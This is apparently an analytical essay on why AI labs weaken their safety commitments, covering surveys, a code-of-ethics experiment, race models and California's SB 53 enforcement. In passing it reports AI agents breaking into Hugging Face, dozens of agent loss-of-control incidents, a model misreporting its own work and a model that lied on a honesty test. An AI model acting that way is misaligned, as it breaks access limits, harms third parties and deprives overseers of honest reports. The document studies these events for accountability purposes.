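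Because academic studies hide employers' names, readers usually can't tell how many participants worked at the labs that build the most capable models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who report concerns, has designed an anonymous survey for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking up and how their employer handles reports. Respondents don't have to name their company. The initiative plans to publish the findings but will not rank the labs, so the survey could reveal shared problems but not which lab keeps its promises best.

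Anonymity makes it hard to keep impostors out of a survey. To detect them, AIWI asks about small details that only a lab employee should know and looks for odd patterns in how people complete the survey. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page but also describes monitoring metadata on survey completion. This contradiction could deter the cautious employees it wants to reach.

Journalists have had more access than researchers, but they haven't sampled interviewees or coded their answers systematically. In a podcast introduction, Qureshi describes how the writer Jasmine Sun went to parties and conferences in Silicon Valley and interviewed AI researchers off the record. Many expected mass job losses, and some thought the technology might kill everyone, but they were building it anyway. Working on a risky product therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone is unaware of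 the risk.

### Does reading a code of ethics change a decision?

Interviewees can describe a promise failing, but it takes an experiment to show what would have happened without it, and this can be done at least for a simple promise. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM's code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

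The researchers asked all participants to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other half that it rested on the ACM code, which they provided in a short version with a link to the full text. Participants then chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each of 11 dilemmas. Most of the dilemmas came from a programmers' forum, and two resembled real scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software that cheated on emissions tests.

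The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. On the dilemma that resembled the Volkswagen scandal, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) would have built the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). The 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on that share runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24. A very large benefit on that question is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one because the groups were so small.

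Mittelstadt's claim that the code had little effect on developers' everyday decisions appears to rest on this study, but it goes beyond what the experiment tested. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do in an imaginary job after reading the code once. The comparison group had also heard that their new employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement of values, not whether stated values have any effect at all.

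McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments and surveys from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where a code of ethics was present, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, which had used business students. Researchers have done little follow-up on people who build AI. Only two of the 161 later studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included a controlled experiment.

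In a side result, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have built the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. A vivid example of what went wrong elsewhere may influence people more than a list of principles. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

Murphy-Hill said in a university press release that he still thought it admirable for the ACM to maintain a good code (NC State, 2018). The study's result is a reason to doubt that circulating principles among AI lab staff will do much by itself. It is much weaker evidence about a safety framework that requires certain tests before release, because participants had no manager, deadline or penalty to consider. A lab could test such a rule directly by randomly assigning some lower-risk products to an early ethics review and others to the usual late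 one, then counting the changes each team made before launch.

### When a safety team closes

Staffing is easier to observe from outside, because companies sometimes announce that they are closing an ethics or safety team, and reporters usually find out about unannounced closures. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but a reorganisation in 2022 had already cut it to about seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product groups. Later in 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the staff to its generative AI group.

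OpenAI has closed at least three such teams. In May 2024 it disbanded the long-term safety team to which it had pledged computing power. That October it broke up a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in 2024, and described this as routine reorganisation. A fair count should also include new teams, because counting only closures would miss the creation of Mission Alignment.

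Moving specialists into product groups can be an improvement. Ali's interviewees had more influence when they joined a project early, and a specialist who sits with the product team doesn't have to wait for an invitation. But that specialist may then report to the manager whose launch they might need to delay. A researcher can test a company's explanation for the move by checking, six months later, how many of the specialists still do the same work, who decides their promotions, and whether they can still stop a release. The researcher may be able to learn the first from professional profiles, but needs a source inside the company for the other two.

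Headcounts are rarer than news of closures. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the number of people there working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16 as staff individually gave up. This is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on which jobs he counted. The share of the workforce would be more informative. In a company of 1,000 people, such a fall would take the share from 3% to 1.6%, or to 0.8% if the company doubled in size at the same time. As with conference sessions, a researcher needs both the number and the share, and a consistent definition of safety work.

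### Who leaves, and who can speak

Some people give their reasons when they resign. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, wrote in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In one week of February 2026, at least four prominent people publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, explained in a newspaper essay that she objected to the company's move into advertising.

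These statements vary widely in usefulness. Leike made a claim about priorities that someone could check against budgets and launch records, and Hitzig objected to a specific business decision. Sharma's phrase could describe almost any demanding job, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic broke a promise, even if he had good reasons for leaving. It would also help to know whether safety researchers leave more often than other researchers at the same lab, since AI companies constantly hire one another's staff.

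People who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. Those who stay may have seen improvements that the leavers missed, but they often own shares whose value depends on the company's success. Contracts can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note that these terms covered even facts already public. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms, and The Information reports that it has since removed the policy.

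Speaking up remains risky without such a contract. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) finds harm to the whistleblower's career in 43–57% of its cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously. Insiders at AI companies may now be more cautious, as AIWI found sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It also followed six people who had given their names. Three had founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one had won a legal case but could not find work.

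A lab's whistleblowing policy affects how much outsiders and managers hear. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scores companies' policies on individual items, each worth up to 10. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged between 4.7 and 4.9, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. OpenAI scored 10 for making its policy easy to find, while Anthropic scored 0. The institute's latest company survey devotes 16 questions to whistleblowing, more than to any other subject, and has a separate set on safety practices and teams. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a legal letter demanding that it stop.

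A good whistleblowing policy can make a company look worse, because staff report more problems when they feel safe doing so. Karl Koch of AIWI therefore wants labs to publish how often staff use their internal reporting channels and what happened to each type of report. When Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* appeared, OpenAI was the only major lab that had published its policy, and it had not committed to releasing those figures. Researchers could use them to see how many concerns led to a change, instead of treating few complaints as good news.

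## Separating commercial pressure from other causes

Labs can break or weaken promises for reasons other than a rush to launch, which employees often blame. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, several possible causes were present at once. Rivals were releasing stronger models, and Anthropic needed revenue to pay for computing power. It was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, a California law on safety frameworks had just taken effect, and its tests for biological danger had given ambiguous results. Comparing the old and new policies shows how much the promise changed, but not which of these causes led to the change.

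The table lists six explanations for a gap between promises and conduct. Several can be true at once, but each leads to a prediction that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Labs cut safety work when rivals gain on them, and welcome a rule that binds everyone | Testing times before and after rivals' surprise launches |
| Need for revenue | Labs cut safety work when money is short, even without a close rival | Budgets and launch records from labs with similar rivals but different finances |
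| Government priorities | Changes follow elections and contracts, mostly on subjects officials care about | Dated drafts, and correspondence with officials |
| Learning that a rule was badly designed | Changes follow failed attempts to apply the rule, and the new rule serves the same purpose at least as well | Ratings of old and new rules by experts who don't know which is which |
| Law replacing voluntary promises | Voluntary promises shrink as legal duties begin, and their content moves into legally binding documents | Clause-by-clause comparison of companies inside and outside the law |
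| Changed vocabulary | Words change, but budgets and tests stay the same | Staff and computing hours by subject |

### A race that neither lab wants

The theory behind the first explanation predates all of the promises. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team's payoff is zero.

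They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses the safety level

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

Here *n* is the number of teams, and *µ* is how widely capability can vary. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, is 0 when a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

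This example has two labs, A and B, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1. Winning with an AI that works is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. The table gives the results for four pairs of choices.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
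| 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 44% |

If both labs take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of winning and nothing goes wrong. But if A cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68%. Even with the 20% risk that its AI fails, A comes out slightly ahead, and B loses a lot. B then does better by cutting its own safety, and both labs keep cutting until they reach 0.5. Each lab now expects half of what it would have had if both had stayed careful, but neither can gain by changing its safety level alone.

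The last row quantifies labs' argument against stopping unilaterally. If A returns to full safety while B stays at 0.5, A's expected payoff halves and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

A binding rule can change the result if the penalty is large enough. If both labs start at full safety, neither can gain more than about 4.4% of the prize by cutting it. A fine of that size is enough to keep them there if it is certain to be imposed, but it has to be 44% if regulators catch only one offender in ten. If the labs are already racing at 0.5, a lab that returns to full safety alone gives up 12.5% of the prize, so the fine has to exceed that amount. A 10% fine would therefore keep labs at full safety if they started there, but would not stop labs that were already racing.

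Two labs can have reason to maintain safety precautions without the threat of a fine if each can check the other's precautions and respond before the race ends. A lab that secretly cuts safety has an expected payoff of 0.54 if its rival doesn't notice, and 0.25 if the rival notices and both return to racing. Cutting safety then benefits the lab only if the chance of discovery is below about 15%.

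In the same example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if both labs know their own and each other's capabilities, because a lab with a close rival has more reason to take risks. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that hiding capabilities makes it harder for two firms to sustain a slower pace. The results differ because the firms in their model can watch each other and adjust over time, while the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. For labs that release models every few months, the repeated version seems more realistic.

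### Objections to the model

The example's result changes with its assumptions. With five labs, safety falls to 0.2. But if there are two labs and each thinks its rival's success is half as good as its own, both choose full safety. A market in which several labs can make money is closer to this second case than to a race with a single winner.

Customers may also pay for safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), firms share a market in proportion to their speed, but a firm that skips precautions may be caught and earn nothing that round. Suppose two firms share a market worth 10 per round, precautions cost 1, and skipping them makes a firm one and a half times as fast. If both firms take precautions, each earns 4. If only one skips them, it earns 6 unless it is caught. Skipping precautions earns less on average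 once the chance of being caught passes one in three, though a large prize for finishing first would raise that threshold.

Commercial pressure can lead a lab to keep its promises as well as to break them. OpenAI's withdrawal of a model that misreported its own work made business sense, because customers would have noticed the misreporting. A weakness in a lab's internal monitoring is much harder for customers to see. If commercial pressure causes the gap, we would expect labs to be more careful about faults that customers can detect than about those they can't.

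Labs may also compete to look careful. Customers and investors who can't inspect a lab's safeguards may judge it by its framework and published reports, so competition could produce more promises and documents without better safeguards. METR's finding that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested is consistent with this. However, it is one case, and Anthropic may have had security reasons for withholding information.

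Finally, a catastrophe would hurt the labs too, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model it ends both firms' profits. When the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or slow down, and when the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Two selfish firms can therefore slow down without a regulator if they believe the risk is large. This suggests another reading of 2026, that several labs became more cautious because their own models' break-ins had raised their estimate of the danger, even though competition was as strong as ever.

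### Experiments and simulations

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, each playing a technology company competing against one other. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the company that got furthest won a prize of 100. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a winner would lose everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

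The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People with a maximum risk of 90% played unsafe about as often as those with 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The design may explain the first result. In a nine-round race, a single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played safe. That move carried a risk of about 7% with the lower maximum and 10% with the higher one, so the two groups faced almost the same temptation.

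In an exploratory analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Being behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

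These patterns are weak support for the race model. The researchers found them only after their predictions had failed, and caution against reading them as cause and effect. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. A better test of commercial pressure would randomly assign participants to develop alone or to compete, with the same payoffs for speed.

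*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tests leading language models as players in this game and finds that they adopt more extreme strategies than people do, so they make poor stand-ins for human decision-makers.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. The simulation runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

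The labs in Gan's model race for two reasons. A faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the difference in risk. Removing it second closes less, and the average across the two orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

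These percentages are not evidence that competition causes most of the haste at real labs, because Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then made competition strong enough to produce that figure. Competition therefore accounts for whatever part of the figure the other assumptions leave unexplained. The simulation is more useful for comparing policies. In it, one lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for all three, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

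Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in the simulation. Its audits could still reduce the risk by encouraging more safety work.

### Timing, ownership and stated reasons

If competition is the cause, we would expect labs to loosen their promises when a rival threatens them. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 looks like an example. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, and that OpenAI released it without safeguards that critics said its framework required.

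Labs release models so often that a lab will often weaken a promise close to a rival's launch by coincidence. If four rivals each launch a notable model an average of every ten weeks, at random times, there is about a 55% chance that at least one launch falls within a week of any given date. A researcher should therefore compare the dates on which a lab weakened its promises with randomly chosen dates, and with the dates on which it strengthened them.

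Timing is more useful for ruling causes out than for confirming them. OpenAI lifted its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Anthropic added its competitor clause that October. The administration that took office in January 2025 can't have caused either change, but it is a plausible cause of Google's decision two weeks later to drop its list of banned applications.

The administration's wishes were clear by September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord the companies signed that day is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Yet OpenAI's decision to withdraw GPT-6.1 Astra had become public the day before, so labs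 don't simply do what the government wants.

Comparing companies is one way to test whether the need for revenue explains the gap. Google and Meta have large advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend heavily on investors. If a shortage of money were the main cause, Google and Meta should have better safety records, but they receive lower grades in the AI Safety Index than the other two. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, but Anthropic's founders were unusually worried about safety from the start, and that could outweigh the effect of its greater need for money.

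Ownership doesn't explain the pattern neatly either. Anthropic has a trust that oversees the company and OpenAI has a nonprofit foundation, yet both companies have weakened important promises. Elon Musk controls xAI and could choose to be patient. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to the Midas Project, it released one that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. There are too few labs, and they differ in too many ways, to isolate the effect of any one difference.

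The reasons the labs give combine several explanations. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. His account supports both commercial pressure and bad design as explanations, because a rule is badly designed if it gives a company that needs to sell its models a reason to misjudge them.

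Zhu found that three-quarters of changes to existing commitments weakened them. Bad design alone does not easily explain this, because labs that were only correcting early mistakes should have found some rules too weak as well as some too strict. Most of the early mistakes may have made rules too strict, but a lab that offers this explanation should be able to show which tests or incidents revealed each mistake.

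Predictions deserve more weight than explanations made after the event. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, and Anthropic dropped its pause pledge nineteen months later. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. The prediction was right, but a policy can also become inconvenient because an official dislikes it or its tests don't work.

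A change in vocabulary almost completely explains some results, such as the disappearance of the word "safety" from the Delhi summit declaration, which still had a passage on secure AI. It can't explain the loss of the pause pledge, because that changed what Anthropic had to do.

Under the race model, we should also expect a lab that feels trapped to want a rule that binds its rivals, and a lab that just wants to go fast to oppose one. OpenAI opposed California's law, SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026. That fits the prediction, but OpenAI made the request after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it also had to respond to an embarrassing accident. Berkowitz suggested that the labs' later endorsement of a slower pace might be their only way to avoid a crackdown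 on terms set by others. Regulatory capture is another possible motive. Estimating what each amendment would cost OpenAI and its smaller competitors would help to separate these motives.

### When a promise gains legal force

Legal duties are a useful comparison because a law can change the penalty for breaking a promise while the market stays much the same. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois are similar, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union's code of practice places comparable duties on its signatories.

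*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the logic of SB 53, under which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. According to a California State Assembly analysis, companies must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law gives companies more reason to keep their promises, but each company still chooses how strict its rules are, so the law doesn't set the common safety standard that would end the race in the two-lab example.

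Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that the law was not simply replacing voluntary promises. Anthropic endorsed the bill but, just before the law took effect, published a separate document to comply with it. The Midas Project describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its detailed commitments in the voluntary policy rather than moving them into the legal document, and it dropped the pause pledge from the voluntary policy a month or two later.

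This comparison is cleaner than most because both documents came from the same company within a few months, so differences in ownership, finances or rivals can't explain why the enforceable one promises less. The likely reason is that a company's lawyers don't want it to risk a penalty for missing an ambitious goal. But the comparison covers only what Anthropic wrote, and the law could still have made the company more careful in practice.

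#### Alleged breaches and enforcement

The first public allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan reports that OpenAI called its framework ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The company said its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

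A second allegation came in September, when Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including on loss of control. This would be a simpler case for a regulator, because it is much easier to check whether a company has published a document than to determine what an ambiguous clause meant.

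The most serious incident, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to the state (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that the same attack was reportable in Europe, though future ones may not be. Counts of reported incidents could therefore differ between California and Europe even if every company complied.

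On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, about seven weeks after serving it with a subpoena. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance, and mentions none under SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. A company can therefore face legal risk for breaking voluntary public promises, even where no AI law covers them.

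According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The difference could reflect competition between labs to look careful, or a policy of publishing only serious incidents. A list of all the incidents with their severity would help to decide between the two explanations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

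Penalties under SB 53 are small, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Only the attorney general can sue, according to the National Law Review. In the two-lab example, a $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would keep careful labs from becoming less careful only if the prize were worth less than about $23 million. Damage to a company's reputation or a court order could be a stronger deterrent.

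The Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. Counting 80 incidents would bring the total for two defendants to $400,000, while counting a million misled customers would bring it to $2.5 billion for each defendant. California also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

### How far the evidence is causal

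Nobody has randomly assigned competition, investors or legal duties to real AI labs. The race models show that competition could make labs less careful than they would like to be, and interviewees and Karnofsky describe this pressure in practice. The dates of the labs' changes, the differences between companies and the labs' stated reasons are mostly consistent with this pressure but don't prove that it was the cause. They do rule out a few simple explanations, such as that changes made in 2024 were caused by a government that took office later.

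Researchers could run a stronger test using SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its penalties apply to large developers, so researchers could compare how long large and small developers tested their models before and after that date. If testing times rose only at large developers, the law would be a plausible cause. But large developers also faced much more public criticism that year, so researchers would need to check whether testing times had begun to rise before the law took effect.

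Rivals' surprise launches would provide a more direct test of whether competition changes a lab's decisions. A lab can't plan for a launch it doesn't expect, so its finances, owners and legal duties will usually be the same the week before and the week after. Assessors with access to launch records could find models that were already in testing when a rival launched unexpectedly, and check whether the lab shortened the remaining tests or overruled more objections than it did for similar models in quieter months. If it did so repeatedly, that would be good evidence that competition changes its decisions. If testing times stayed the same, competition, the labs' preferred explanation for relaxing their promises, would look like a much weaker one.
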